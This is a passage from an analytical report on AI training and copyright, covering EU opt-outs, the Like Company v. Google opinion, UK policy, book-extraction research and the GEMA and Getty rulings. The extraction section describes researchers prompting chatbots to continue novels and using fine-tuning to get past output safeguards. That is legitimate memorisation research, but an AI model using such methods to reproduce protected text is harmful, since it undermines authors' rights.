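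This is a clear improvement, but a publisher can easily get it wrong. A group headed by an asterisk never matches the new heading, so none of a site's existing rules count as the shared signal. On 1 March 2027, Microsoft will also stop treating two older tags, NoArchive and NoCache, as an AI opt-out, according to Rijo's *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out* (2026). A publisher that relies on those tags and misses the announcement will lose its opt-out at Microsoft. The companies also interpret the signal differently. The draft covers only training, but Google will also apply the signal to pages that Gemini looks up to answer a question.

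None of the three companies honoured the signal yet when they announced it. Abu-Fadel (2026) points out in *Four AI firms back training opt-out token, but enforcement remains voluntary* that publishers still depend on the companies to comply. That is true of the technical standard, which, like robots.txt, can't physically stop a crawler. In Europe, though, a company that ignores a valid opt-out can't rely on Article 4, and its copy probably infringes. The harder problem for Like Company is finding out whether its opt-out was ignored, because its server records which crawlers visited but not what their operators did with the pages afterwards.

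The opt-out also comes too late for much of the site. If Like Company adds the new lines today, crawlers may already have copied its articles for years. Those copies were lawful if the site had no valid reservation at the time, and Article 4 sets no deadline for deleting them. Each new training run makes further copies, so there is a good argument that an AI company has to check for an opt-out before every run. The directive doesn't state this explicitly, and it doesn't require companies to retrain finished models.

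The lines also do not cover copies held elsewhere, even lawful ones such as an article republished on another site with permission. The opt-out in effect applies only to a particular web address, even though copyright protects the article wherever it appears.

### Refusals that a machine can read

Many websites prohibit mining in their terms of use, which are written in ordinary language for people to read. Robert Kneschke, a German photographer, relied on such terms when he sued LAION, a non-profit that had compiled a free dataset of almost six billion links to images, each with a description. LAION had downloaded one of his photographs from the site of a stock agency whose terms prohibited automated downloading, so that its software could check whether the description matched the picture.

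The Hamburg Regional Court ruled for LAION in September 2024. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, the court treated the creation of the dataset as mining for scientific research under the German version of Article 3, so the agency's refusal made no difference. Kneschke argued that the dataset's real purpose was to help machines generate pictures. According to Wolters Kluwer's *Kneschke vs. LAION*, the judges answered that a general intention to obtain AI output later did not affect whether making the dataset was legal. They also thought the EU's legislators had settled the matter in the AI Act of 2024, which refers to the mining exception.

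Hamburg's higher regional court dismissed Kneschke's appeal in December 2025 and held that LAION could rely on the commercial exception as well. The agency's refusal did not prevent this, because Kneschke had not shown that software available in 2021, when LAION made the copy, could have read and acted on a sentence in the terms of use. The court allowed a further appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice.

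Companies could get round opt-outs if a non-profit used the research exception to gather works that their owners had withheld, then passed them on. The LAION dataset limits this risk because it contains links to images, not the images themselves. A company training on it has to download each image itself, and that new copy falls under Article 4, which lets owners opt out.

In October 2024 an Amsterdam court ruled against newspaper publishers who had sued HowardsHome, a news aggregator that offers AI-written summaries. The publishers' files had named the crawlers of a few AI companies, and the court did not accept this as a reservation against everybody else. The law firm Hannes Snellman calls the requirements strict. They are hard on publishers, who at the time had no practical way to refuse all AI training while still admitting search engines. The shared signal of 2026 should solve that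 problem for publishers who use it.

### Like Company v. Google

Like Company is also the claimant in the first generative AI case to reach the EU Court of Justice. It sued Google in Hungary for training Gemini on its articles and for repeating them in Gemini's answers between June 2023 and May 2024. It relies on the press publishers' right, which the 2019 directive created to give publishers control over how internet companies use their articles online, and does not claim copyright in the articles.

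Its only example concerned a singer called Kozsó, who wanted to bring freshwater dolphins to an aquarium at the lake. Someone asked Gemini to summarise the site's article about this plan. Gemini's summary described a 25-by-15-metre pool and critics who feared for the environment, neither of which appeared in the article.

The Hungarian court sent four questions to the EU's Court of Justice, two about training and two about answers. The Grand Chamber, which hears the most important cases, held a hearing on 10 March 2026, according to Google's law firm, Hengeler Mueller. *Comment of the European Copyright Society on the request for preliminary ruling* (Mezei, Kretschmer and colleagues, 2026) urged the judges to be careful. The society is a group of academics that takes no funding or instructions from either side.

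On 3 November 2026 Maciej Szpunar, one of the court's Advocates General, proposed an answer. Advocates General are independent advisers whom the judges often follow but don't have to. The judges are now deliberating and will rule later.

Szpunar would decline to answer the questions about training, for two reasons reported in the Court of Justice of the EU's press release *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026). Nothing showed that Google had trained Gemini on Like Company's articles, and the publishers' right would not cover training anyway, because training is not an "online use" of a press publication.

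The *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026) accepts that training involves reproduction but concludes that the mining exception in Article 4 generally permits it, and that this satisfies the three-step test. The Opinion describes some of its views on these hypothetical questions as provisional.

Szpunar therefore disagrees with scholars on both sides. Bonadio's *Preserving balance in the EU digital single market* (2026) argues that training is not reproduction, because it encodes statistical patterns instead of fixing anyone's expression, and offers Article 4 only as an alternative defence. Stober and Dornis think generative training is not mining. The IPKat's *TDM exceptions (not just the three-step test) don’t allow all unlicensed AI* (2025) likewise objects to treating the exceptions as permission for AI development in general. In November 2025 a Munich court refused to apply the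 mining exception to song lyrics that a model had memorised.

The directive's wording favours Szpunar. Its definition covers "any" automated analysis and isn't limited to the patterns and correlations it lists. A model's weights are largely information about patterns in text. The AI Act also supports him, though less than the Hamburg judges thought. It came five years after the directive, and a mention in its preamble cannot widen an exception in another law. The mention does show that legislators knew about chatbots and assumed the exception applied to them.

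Szpunar attached two conditions to training, according to *EuGH-Gutachten* (Cornelißen, 2026). A developer may not take works from obviously illegal sources, such as shadow libraries, or bypass technical protections. It must also obey opt-outs. Szpunar accepts robots.txt and Google-Extended as valid, as well as a refusal in the terms of use if current crawlers can reliably understand it. The refusal in the terms of Kneschke's agency could therefore have been ineffective in 2021, while the same wording could be binding now that software reads ordinary prose well. This is a sensible reading of "machine-readable", but an owner can't be sure that her refusal counts until a court has heard experts on what crawlers could do at the time.

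This is stricter on piracy than the American rulings. Judge Chhabria excused Meta's downloads from shadow libraries because they served a fair use. If the court follows Szpunar, a developer who copies the same files in Europe will have no exception to rely on.

### When an answer replaces the article

Szpunar considered Gemini's answers the central issue in the case. Gemini can look up web pages in real time and write an answer from them, which he regarded as an online use of a publisher's articles. This use may infringe the publisher's right if the chatbot reached the article unlawfully, for example by getting round a paywall, or if the answer recognisably reuses the article's form of expression to the point where a reader no longer needs the original. Repeating the facts does not infringe, because the right protects a publisher's investment in its articles and doesn't give it a monopoly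 on the news.

The company that runs the chatbot is responsible if such uses are inherent in its business model or if it has taken no credible and effective measures against them. Szpunar also rejected Google's argument that publishers who put articles online without a paywall silently agree to this reuse. But Szpunar doubted that the dolphin answer infringed, Rijo reports.

Reuters' *Setback for Google* (2026) is therefore incomplete. Google would lose its argument that it can use anything on the open web in its answers for free, but it would win on training and probably on the dolphin article.

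For a site funded by advertising, the freedom to repeat facts may matter more than the new limit. Most people who read about the singer's plan want to know what he said, not how a local reporter phrased it. A chatbot can tell them in different words without infringing, and they will not see the site's advertisements. Like Company could put up a paywall or opt out of Gemini's lookups, but either step might also lose it readers.

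Schrepel (2026), in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, criticises the opinion on similar grounds. He counts 34 assumptions about the market in it, 18 of them without a source. The central assumption is that publishers can bargain with companies like Google, but no competition authority has found that they can. If a small publisher can't afford to refuse, the right to refuse won't earn it a licence fee.

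### The AI Act's duties

The AI Act gives developers of general-purpose models duties that apply whether or not a copyright owner sues. These models, such as the ones behind chatbots, can do many different tasks. A company that offers one in the EU must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and Wolters Kluwer's *Are the European TDM Exceptions Applicable to GenAI Training?* notes that this includes observing opt-outs under Article 4. The company must also publish a summary of the content it used for training.

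These duties took effect in August 2025, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine companies that break them. The act's preamble says that the copyright policy must cover training wherever it took place, so that companies can't avoid European opt-outs by training in California. But a copyright owner can't sue under the AI Act for her own losses. She would need a copyright claim, and copyright law generally applies only to copying within the country concerned.

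In July 2025 the Commission published a code of practice that explains how companies can comply. Companies that sign its copyright chapter promise to follow robots.txt, respect paywalls, keep their crawlers off known piracy sites, take steps against infringing output and give copyright owners a way to complain. Signing is voluntary. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety chapter.

Szpunar suggests that owners use the published summaries to check whether developers have respected their opt-outs. This would rarely help a site the size of Like Company's. Under the Commission's template, developers list the main datasets and, for material they crawled themselves, only the top 10 per cent of web domains by amount of content taken. A local news site will probably be missing from the list even if the developer copied it.

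### The European Parliament and its critics

In March 2026 the European Parliament adopted a resolution asking for tougher rules. The resolution can't change the law, since the Commission has to propose legislation first. The Parliament's *Report on copyright and generative artificial intelligence* (2026), which its legal affairs committee sent to the full chamber in February, calls existing opt-outs "often impractical". A legal study for the committee had come to a similar conclusion. According to Mondaq, copyright owners often lack the technical means to opt out.

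The committee made four main requests:

- The EU's intellectual property office should manage a list of opt-outs in a few standard formats, without cancelling any that owners have already declared.
- Developers should disclose an itemised list of the protected works they used, including works that a chatbot looks up to answer questions.
- If a developer doesn't disclose fully, courts should presume that it used the owner's work unless it proves otherwise.
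- Developers should pay for works through negotiated licences, and the Commission should look for a way to make them pay for past use.

A central list could fix the fault in robots.txt, because an owner could register an article once instead of opting out separately at every web address where it appears. Developers would then need software that recognises the article, as YouTube's Content ID recognises a song, and somebody would have to stop people from registering works they don't own.

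The itemised list is less realistic, because a developer can record the addresses of the pages it crawled but can't tell who owns each photograph and paragraph on billions of pages. A searchable record of those addresses would give publishers most of what they need.

The presumption is the strongest of these ideas. In the Hungarian case, Szpunar called the questions about training hypothetical partly because Like Company couldn't prove that Google had used its articles, and only Google knew whether it had. A presumption would put the burden of proof on the company that has the records. Like Company still wouldn't have won, because the press publishers' right doesn't cover training, but a presumption would help an author with an ordinary copyright claim.

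Biga opposes this presumption of use in a policy brief that Meta paid for. He considers it a major barrier to data, comparable to requiring a licence for every item. He defends the present opt-out as a balance, though one that gives up some of the economic growth an unrestricted exception could bring, and agrees with the Parliament that opt-outs need clear standards. His objection is weak if the presumption applies only to companies that fail to disclose, because they can avoid it by disclosing. It would be stronger if the law demanded an itemised list that nobody could complete, because the presumption would then apply to every developer.

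The committee rejected a flat-rate global licence for developers because it wanted owners to remain free to refuse and to set their own price. EU law may require similar freedom in schemes for the press. In a Belgian case, Advocate General Szpunar advised on 19 November that a state may supervise pay negotiations between publishers and internet companies and make the companies supply information. He also advised that publishers must remain able to refuse permission or give it for free, and that neither side can be forced to sign an agreement (Court of Justice of the EU, *Advocate General Szpunar examines the compatibility with EU law of Belgian legislation*, 2026).

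The Commission must review the 2019 directive, but not before June 2026. The committee asked it to assess urgently, before that review, whether existing law deals adequately with AI training. In December 2025 the Commission had already begun consulting on which machine-readable opt-outs developers should honour. A list of accepted opt-outs would be a modest reform, but it could arrive much sooner than a new directive.

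### Britain's abandoned preference

British law has had a mining exception since 2014, but only for non-commercial research. In 2022 the government planned to extend it to all purposes with no opt-out, then dropped the plan after the creative industries protested. In December 2024 a new government consulted on four options: leaving the law alone, requiring a licence in every case, allowing all mining, or allowing mining unless the owner opted out. It preferred the last as a compromise, together with transparency rules. This would have brought British law close to Article 4.

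Creators objected that the opt-out would make them work to protect what they already owned. A photographer would have to find and label every copy of her pictures, including those on clients' websites, and until she did, a company could copy them without asking. In February 2025 more than 1,000 musicians released an album of recordings of empty studios, using the track titles to accuse the government of legalising music theft.

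Developers didn't want the compromise either. OpenAI told the government that it preferred a broad exception without an opt-out, and pointed to the uncertainty that opt-outs had caused in Europe. Companies can train models in countries with looser rules, so a strict British law might move training abroad without earning British authors anything.

The dispute then held up a bill on data. The House of Lords, led on this issue by the film director Beeban Kidron, voted repeatedly to make developers disclose which works they had used, and the House of Commons repeatedly removed the requirement. The bill passed in June 2025 after the government agreed to publish a report on copyright and AI, with an assessment of the economic effects, within nine months.

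More than 11,500 people and organisations answered the consultation. Among those who used the online form, 88 per cent wanted a licence in every case and only 3 per cent supported the government's preferred compromise. Because respondents chose to take part, and campaigns had encouraged creators to do so, the figures don't measure public opinion, but they do show that the compromise had hardly any support among those who cared most about it.

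In its March 2026 report, the government said it no longer had a preferred option and chose to collect more evidence before changing the law. Commercial developers who copy works in Britain therefore still have no mining exception, and British authors still have no right to know who copied their work.

### Japan and Singapore

Japan and Singapore allow commercial mining with no opt-out. Japan's exception, in force since 2019, covers uses whose purpose is not to enjoy the ideas or feelings a work expresses, unless the use unreasonably prejudices the owner's interests. The government's standard example of such prejudice is copying a database that its owner sells for data analysis. Singapore's exception, from 2021, requires lawful access, so a publisher can still put its articles behind a paywall. But a contract can't override the exception, so once a developer has subscribed, a clause against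 mining has no effect.

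## How much of a book a model stores: the extraction experiments

An exception for text and data mining is easiest to defend if a model learns from a book without storing it. AI companies tell courts that a model contains only "statistical correlations", while the writers suing them describe models as giant copying machines. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) tested both descriptions on 200 books and 14 models with published weights. Most of the models had memorised almost nothing of most books, but one had memorised a few famous books nearly whole. One of the researchers, the law professor Mark Lemley, has represented Meta and Anthropic in copyright cases, but the finding of near-complete memorisation is awkward for Meta, which made that model.

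### Matches too long for chance

Lemley and Cooper explain that even the people who build models generally don't know where in the weights a particular text is stored. Researchers therefore can't find a novel by inspecting a model, so they give the model the first part of a passage from its training data and check whether it continues the passage word for word.

A short match proves little, since any competent model will follow "once upon" with "a time". The experiments usually require a match of at least 50 tokens (words or pieces of words), which is about 37 English words.

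Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, show why the number of tokens requested matters. They tested OLMo 2 32B, a model with public training data, on 5,000 Wikipedia passages from that data and 5,000 from entries dated after the data ended. When they asked for the next ten tokens, the model got 7.54 per cent of the training passages right, but also about 1.8 per cent of the new ones, which it could not have memorised. Roughly a quarter of the apparent memorisation could therefore have been correct guesses. When they asked for 50 tokens, the model got 0.74 per cent of the training passages right and almost none of the new ones.

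Chatbots usually choose each token partly at random, so a passage may appear on one attempt and not on the next. Researchers who have the model's weights can directly calculate the chance of a passage appearing by multiplying the probabilities of all its tokens. The chance falls quickly as the passage gets longer. A model that gives every correct token a 90 per cent probability has about a 0.5 per cent chance of producing a 50-token passage in full.

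If a passage has a 1 per cent chance of appearing on each attempt, the chance that it never appears in 100 independent attempts is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. The chance that it appears at least once is therefore about 63 per cent. For a probability *p* and *n* independent attempts, the chance of at least one appearance is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A 95 per cent chance of seeing this passage at least once would require about 300 attempts.

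Exact matching also misses copies that differ by even a comma. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) counted near-exact matches as well, and the share of Wikipedia passages extractable from OLMo 2 32B rose from 1.42 to 2.57 per cent.

### Two hundred books

Cooper and colleagues took the 200 books from Books3, a collection of pirated books. They picked half at random and chose the rest to include bestsellers, obscure titles and books by authors who were suing Meta.

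The researchers moved through each book ten characters at a time, using 50 tokens as the prompt and the next 50 as the test, which gave about 27,000 tests for *The Great Gatsby* alone. They counted a passage as memorised if the model had at least a one in 1,000 chance of producing it. To check this threshold, they ran the same tests on four books published after the models' training. Apart from copyright notices and popular quotations, no passage in those books came close to the threshold.

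The table shows the share of each of two novels that lies in passages a model has at least a one in 100 chance of producing. *Sandman Slim* is by Richard Kadrey, a plaintiff in *Kadrey v. Meta*. The number in each model's name is its size in billions of weights.

| Model | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | *Sandman Slim* |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.89% | 0.38% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.48% | 0.27% |
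| Pythia 12B | 0.40% | 0.34% |

All three models were trained on Books3, so a book's presence in the training data is a poor guide to how much of it a model will memorise. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised effectively all of George Orwell's *1984*, but only about 0.6 per cent of random passages from Books3. A company that cited only the average could therefore make memorisation look like a rare fault.

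The probabilities for *Harry Potter* were so high that the researchers tried to recover the whole novel. They gave Llama 3.1 70B only the opening characters, "Mr. and Mrs. D", then repeatedly fed its own output back to it. When it stopped at the end of a chapter, they supplied the next chapter number. The model wrote out almost the entire 304-page book. On a scale where 1 means identical, the copy scored 0.992, differing mostly in formatting or American spelling. The researchers call this an extreme case, unlike most of the other books they tested.

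The experts in the lawsuit against Meta had extracted very little of the plaintiffs' books from Llama, and Cooper and colleagues also found little of most of them. An exception was *We Were Eight Years in Power* by Ta-Nehisi Coates, most of which they could extract from Llama 3.1 70B in short pieces by using longer prompts from the book. A failed extraction therefore doesn't rule out that another method, or the same method on another model, might extract more.

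### Asking commercial chatbots

Llama's published weights let researchers calculate every probability. Most people use chatbots that companies run on their own servers, with extra training and filters to keep protected text out of the answers. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four of these chatbots in August and September 2025 for *Extracting books from production language models*. They gave each one the opening of a book, asked it to continue exactly, and kept asking for more. They counted only near-exact passages of at least 100 words.

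When simply asked, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro produced 76.8 per cent of the first *Harry Potter* novel, and xAI's Grok 3 produced 70.3 per cent. Gemini's longest near-exact passage was 9,070 words long. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did not comply at first, but their safeguards could fail, and when Claude's did, it produced nearly the whole novel.

Most tests of other books yielded 10 per cent or less. Ahmed and colleagues had mainly picked books that Llama 3.1 70B was known to have memorised, so a randomly chosen novel would probably yield less. None of the four models could get past the opening of *The Duchess War*, a romance from 2012. But a small percentage of a long book can still be a lot of text. Grok 3 produced 1.3 per cent of *A Game of Thrones*, or about 3,700 words.

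The researchers adjusted the settings separately for each model to get as much text as they could, so the figures can't be used to rank the companies. The method still worked on some of the systems in December 2025, three months after the researchers warned the companies. Newer models have since replaced all four, and their developers may have changed both the training data and the filters, so these percentages are a poor guide to what a chatbot would produce today.

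### How five-word matches inflate the result

Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, reported high figures for many more books. They fine-tuned three models, training them further on the narrow task of expanding plot summaries into full prose. They then gave the models summaries of passages from other books and collected 100 attempts at each passage. By their measure, the models reproduced as much as 85 to 90 per cent of some books, even after fine-tuning only on novels by a different author.

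People planning lawsuits began asking A. Feder Cooper, who had worked on both of the earlier book studies, whether they could cite this result. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) answered that the method behind the headline figure was invalid. Cooper has a competing method, but the criticisms hold up well when checked against the study's own numbers.

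The first problem is that the study counted matches as short as five words between a model's output and any part of the book. With 100 attempts at every passage, the models wrote about 100 times as much text as the book contained, so they had many chances to produce a phrase like "two cups on the table" by chance.

Cooper complained that the study did not report how long its matches were. A version of the paper does report the lengths, and they support the complaint. When the models had trained on one author and the test books were by others, the matches covered 48.5 per cent of a book on average. More than three-quarters of that coverage came from runs of five to nine words. If only runs of 20 words or more counted, the average would fall to roughly 6 per cent.

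In that version, Liu and colleagues also tested how much text would match by chance, by comparing the models' output with unrelated books. The matches still covered 11 per cent of those books on average. This is well below the main result, but far too high to treat every five-word match as memorised text.

The second problem is that the summaries revealed some of the text. They were about half as long as the passages and described the events in the same order, often with the same names and phrases. The researchers discounted any five-word run that the model could have copied from the summary, but a model could also rebuild a sentence from scattered words. In Cooper's invented example, a summary mentions Frodo, his companion Sam and a decision to go down to the marsh. The model writes "Frodo and Sam went down to the marsh", which happens to be the wording in the book. The study would count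 all eight words as memorised.

Liu and colleagues checked whether summaries closer to the original led to longer matches, and found almost no correlation. This is decent evidence that leakage doesn't explain the long matches, but the check used only the longest match for each passage, and the headline figure consists mostly of short ones. The comparison with unrelated books can't detect leakage, because the summaries described different books. Cooper's suggestion of running the whole procedure on books published after the models' training would be a better test, because any match would have to come from chance or from the summary.

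The long passages are much harder to dismiss, and Cooper accepts them as real extraction. One unbroken match was more than 460 words long. Matching runs of at least 50 words from OpenAI's GPT-4o covered 68.9 per cent of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline*. Fine-tuning can therefore make a chatbot produce text that its safeguards normally block, so a company that lets customers fine-tune its models can't assume those safeguards will still work. The study doesn't show that this works for most books.

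### Why famous books stick

Repetition is probably the main reason models memorise some works more than others. A bestseller can appear in a training dataset many times, as pirated copies, extracts and quotations. The seven largest models that Cooper and colleagues examined had all memorised the same two stretches of Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, both containing lines widely quoted online. Microsoft's Phi 4, which had not trained on whole copyrighted books, could still reproduce the Bible verses and the Barack Obama speech quoted in Coates's book.

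Liu and colleagues similarly found that books with more ratings on the review site Goodreads scored higher on their measure, with a rank correlation of 0.70. The measure is flawed, but its flaws alone are unlikely to explain such a strong link with popularity.

They also argue that the models had probably trained on complete pirated books, because about 90 per cent of the extracted passages longer than 150 words were missing from two huge collections of web text. But only about 13 per cent were missing when they ignored differences in capital letters and punctuation. This weakens their evidence, because it means most of the passages were on the web in some form, though a model could also have learned them from a pirated copy.

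Models of similar size can memorise very different amounts of the same book, and repetition doesn't explain why. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised about 49 per cent of Paulo Coelho's *The Alchemist*, while Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B had memorised about 6 per cent. Larger models generally memorise more, and Meta's newer Llama models memorised more of particular books than its older ones did. Developers can reduce memorisation by removing duplicates from the training data, but researchers don't fully understand why a model memorises one passage and not another.

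This pattern affects who could benefit from a rule about stored text. J.K. Rowling would have strong evidence against the maker of Llama 3.1 70B, while a little-known novelist would probably have none, even if the company had trained on all her books. Yet Judge Chhabria expected market dilution to hurt little-known writers most.

Authors would also find it hard to sue over memorisation as a group. The authors in the Anthropic settlement all complained of pirated downloads, but a memorisation claim would need a separate test for each book and each model. Cooper and colleagues therefore think such claims are poorly suited to class actions.

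### From stored text to lost sales

A model can store text that no user will ever see. Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared *The Da Vinci Code* with a later Dan Brown book that Llama 3.1 70B could not have trained on. The model assigned passages covering 68.5 per cent of the older novel a higher probability than anything in the later book, excluding material quoted from elsewhere. The researchers treat those passages as memorised. The test depends on how well the two books match, but it is a sensible way to separate memory from a good imitation of Brown's style.

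Only 12.3 per cent of the novel was likely to appear word for word within 100,000 attempts. At a thousand attempts a second, extracting a passage just above the threshold would take nearly seven times the age of the universe. The courts must decide whether the law should treat such text as a copy, but readers could not use it in place of the book.

Commercial chatbots filter the model's output, so even text that is easy to extract from the weights may not reach users. OpenAI counted how often the suing authors' text appeared in ChatGPT's conversation logs and found it very rarely. This is the best available evidence on what users receive, but it is a defendant's own figure and covers only one product and a limited set of books. Nobody can make a similar count for Llama, because people run it on their own computers.

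A user who does receive part of a novel may never have intended to buy it, and pirate sites offer the whole book for free. The *Harry Potter* test on Gemini 2.5 Pro cost $2.44, less than most paperbacks, but about a quarter of the book was missing. The nearly complete copy from Claude cost about $120. The fine-tuning study's method would be an even worse way to get a book. Cooper's estimate for GPT-4o alone works out at roughly $140 a title, and the result would be fragments that a reader could put in order only by consulting the original.

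The extraction experiments measured only text. To show lost sales, researchers would have to study buyers, as economists did with file sharing. The results may matter more for short works, because a much shorter extract can replace the original. The 37 words that researchers treat as the minimum for memorisation could be the whole chorus of a song.

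## Song lyrics, stock photographs and liability for output

A chatbot can reproduce a song's full lyrics in one answer, and popular lyrics appear on so many websites that models tend to memorise them. On 11 November 2025, a Munich court held OpenAI liable for copying the lyrics of nine German songs. A week earlier, the High Court in London had ruled that an image generator trained on stock photographs was not an infringing copy of them.

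### Nine songs in Munich

The claimant in Munich was GEMA, a society that collects royalties for composers, lyricists and music publishers. The nine songs in its claim included Kristina Bach's "Atemlos" and Herbert Grönemeyer's "Männer", according to Conventus Law's *Landmark Ruling Of The Munich Regional Court (GEMA V OpenAI)*. GEMA argued that GPT-4 and GPT-4o had memorised the lyrics and could reproduce them almost word for word.

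GEMA had to prove memorisation from the model's outputs, as researchers do when they test models on books. In its judgment *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), LG München I accepted as evidence a comparison between the original lyrics and the model's answer to a simple prompt. If the prompt contains none of the lyric and the answer contains most of it, the words must have come from the model.

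German law treats a work as reproduced when it is physically fixed in a form that people can perceive, at least indirectly. The judges held that memorised lyrics met this definition, because the weights are stored on a server and a prompt makes the model output the words. They compared the model to an MP3 file, which discards part of the sound but is still a copy of the song.

The mining exception did not protect OpenAI from liability because, as Meese (2025) explains in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI*, it covered the copies made to assemble the training data but not the training of the model itself. The judges reasoned that mining extracts information about works, whereas a model that memorises a lyric stores the lyric itself. On that reasoning, training on a song that the model did not memorise might still be lawful.

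OpenAI also argued that its users were responsible for the answers. According to Piracy Monitor's *GEMA wins against OpenAI in German music copyright lawsuit*, the judges disagreed because OpenAI had chosen the training data, designed the models and trained them, and because the prompts were so simple that the models determined the content of the answers. Mistakes in the lyrics were no defence either, since the original parts remained recognisable.

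According to Bar and Bench's *Law and ChatGPT*, the judges found OpenAI at least negligent because it had known about memorisation since 2021, and they refused to give it six months to comply. The order bars OpenAI from storing the lyrics on infrastructure in Germany. OpenAI appealed to Munich's higher regional court, and the case was still pending at the end of July 2026, as the music site laut.de reported in *KI-Urteil* (2026).

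Szpunar discussed the status of a trained model in his opinion on Google's Gemini, but advised the EU Court of Justice not to answer the questions about training. If the court follows his advice, the Munich appeal judges will have to decide for themselves whether weights can hold a copy, or refer their own question to the court.

### Stock photographs in London

Getty Images, which sells licences for photographs, sued Stability AI, the British company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, but dropped most of its copyright case before judgment. Tobitt (2025) reports in *Getty vs Stability AI copyright ruling UK* that Getty withdrew its claim about training because it had no evidence that Stability had trained the model in Britain. Getty also withdrew its claim about copied pictures in the output after Stability blocked the prompts that had produced them, according to SCL's *High Court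 issues eagerly-awaited judgment in Getty v Stability AI case*.

The remaining claim concerned imports. British law forbids a company to import or distribute an article that is an "infringing copy", which can include an article made abroad if making it in Britain would have infringed copyright. Getty argued that copying photographs in the course of making Stable Diffusion was enough to make the model an infringing copy. William Fry's *Getty Images v Stability AI* points out that Getty did not claim the model contained any of its photographs.

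Justice Joanna Smith agreed with Getty that an article could be intangible, so a downloaded model could count as one, but she rejected the rest of Getty's argument. She found that after training "the Model itself does not store any of those Copyright Works" (quoted by the law firm Wiggin, 2025). An article that had never contained a copy could not be an infringing copy. On this reasoning, illegal copying during training does not by itself make the resulting model an infringing copy.

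In December 2025 Smith gave Getty permission to appeal. She thought the appeal had a real prospect of success, on a point where "the minds of reasonable lawyers may differ", according to Chambers' *Copyright and AI remain in focus for 2026*. She refused Stability permission to challenge her finding of trade mark infringement. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* reports that Getty took its case to the Court of Appeal in 2026. A key question in the appeal is whether an article must store a copy of a work to count as an infringing copy, according to Burges Salmon's *Getty Images v Stability AI*.

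Getty's theory is much broader than GEMA's. GEMA had to show that a model could produce its songs. If Getty is right, a company could infringe British copyright by importing a model that has memorised nothing, just because someone copied the works while training it abroad.

### How far the rulings conflict

Most of the difference comes from the evidence and the claims. The Munich judges had pages of lyrics that ChatGPT had produced on request. Smith no longer had to decide any claim about copied output, and nobody argued that the photographs were in the weights, so nobody seriously challenged her finding on that point.

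In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues took 350,000 of the most duplicated images in Stable Diffusion's training data and generated 500 pictures from each image's caption. They recovered about 100 of the originals. That tiny share supports Smith's description of what the model usually does, but the owner of one of those images could have challenged it in London with GEMA's argument.

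The claims also rested on different law. The English claim depended on a statute about imports, while GEMA relied on the basic right of reproduction and complained about copies in Germany. The one real disagreement was over whether learned patterns can be copies. Smith treated weights as the product of learned patterns and therefore not as copies, whereas the Munich judges considered a pattern detailed enough to reproduce a lyric to be a copy of it. Her reasoning does not rule out their result, because under her reading of the statute a model that did store a photograph could be an infringing article.

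The Freelance's *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (2026), published by a British journalists' union branch, therefore goes too far in describing a direct contradiction. It reports on a second case, in which Munich Regional Court I (2026) ruled for GEMA against Suno, an American music generator, on 31 July. Suno had trained on millions of recordings and had bypassed YouTube's download protection to copy the six songs in the case.

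GEMA's staff and lawyers gave Suno the original lyrics, the title and a style such as "80s, Synth pop, male voices". They supplied no melody, so a close match to the tune of "Forever Young" is good evidence that the model had learned it. But they entered the same prompt 176 times for "Atemlos" and 124 times for "Big in Japan", against only four times for "Mambo No. 5". Each prompt produced two tracks, and GEMA chose the output that showed the infringement most clearly. The results are therefore better evidence of what the model can produce than of what an ordinary customer would hear.

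The judges again found copies in both the model and its output. They also ruled on training in the United States, which the English case could not do. They applied American fair use law and ordered Suno to stop training on these songs. German law on collecting societies allowed GEMA to bring the whole dispute in Munich. Bristows' *GEMA v Suno* notes that the judgment is not final.

### Whether weights are a copy

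Cooper and Grimmelmann made the American version of GEMA's argument in 2024. The US statute defines a copy as a material object in which a work is fixed by any method, and from which people can perceive or reproduce the work, if necessary "with the aid of a machine or device". A drive that holds a model's weights is a material object. If a user can get a near-exact copy of a chapter from the model with a short prompt that does not contain the chapter, the chapter must have been fixed in the drive.

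This argument covers only the works a model has memorised. Even then, the model isn't necessarily illegal, because a court could find the copy inside it to be fair use, as Judge Alsup did in Anthropic's case.

TechnoLlama's *Victory for GEMA in Germany against OpenAI* criticises the Munich judges for using the word "storage", since a model keeps no separate record of a song. The objection to the wording is reasonable, but it doesn't explain where the lyrics in the model's output came from.

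The best reply is that a chatbot may produce a passage on one attempt in two or one in a million, while a music player produces the same song from an MP3 file every time. The statute doesn't set the probability at which a possible text becomes a copy, so somebody has to choose it. Lemley and Cooper write that nobody in copyright law has had to decide whether information that "might or might not" produce a work is a copy of it. They expect judges to apply a functional test, based on how easy the work is to extract. Cooper also co-wrote the earlier article with Grimmelmann, so the reply refines that article's argument more than it opposes it.

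*Lost in (incidental) memorization*, a guest post on IPKat, proposes a similar limit, under which a copy exists only if people can perceive it through normal use of the medium, but acknowledges that this doesn't solve the whole problem.

The appeal to probability is weaker than it looks for famous songs. According to the *Suno* judgment, a language model always calculates the same probabilities from the same input. Randomness enters afterwards, when software picks the next token. If the correct token is the most probable one at every step, an operator can get the lyric every time by setting the software to always choose the most probable token, so the comparison with an MP3 file is fair for that lyric.

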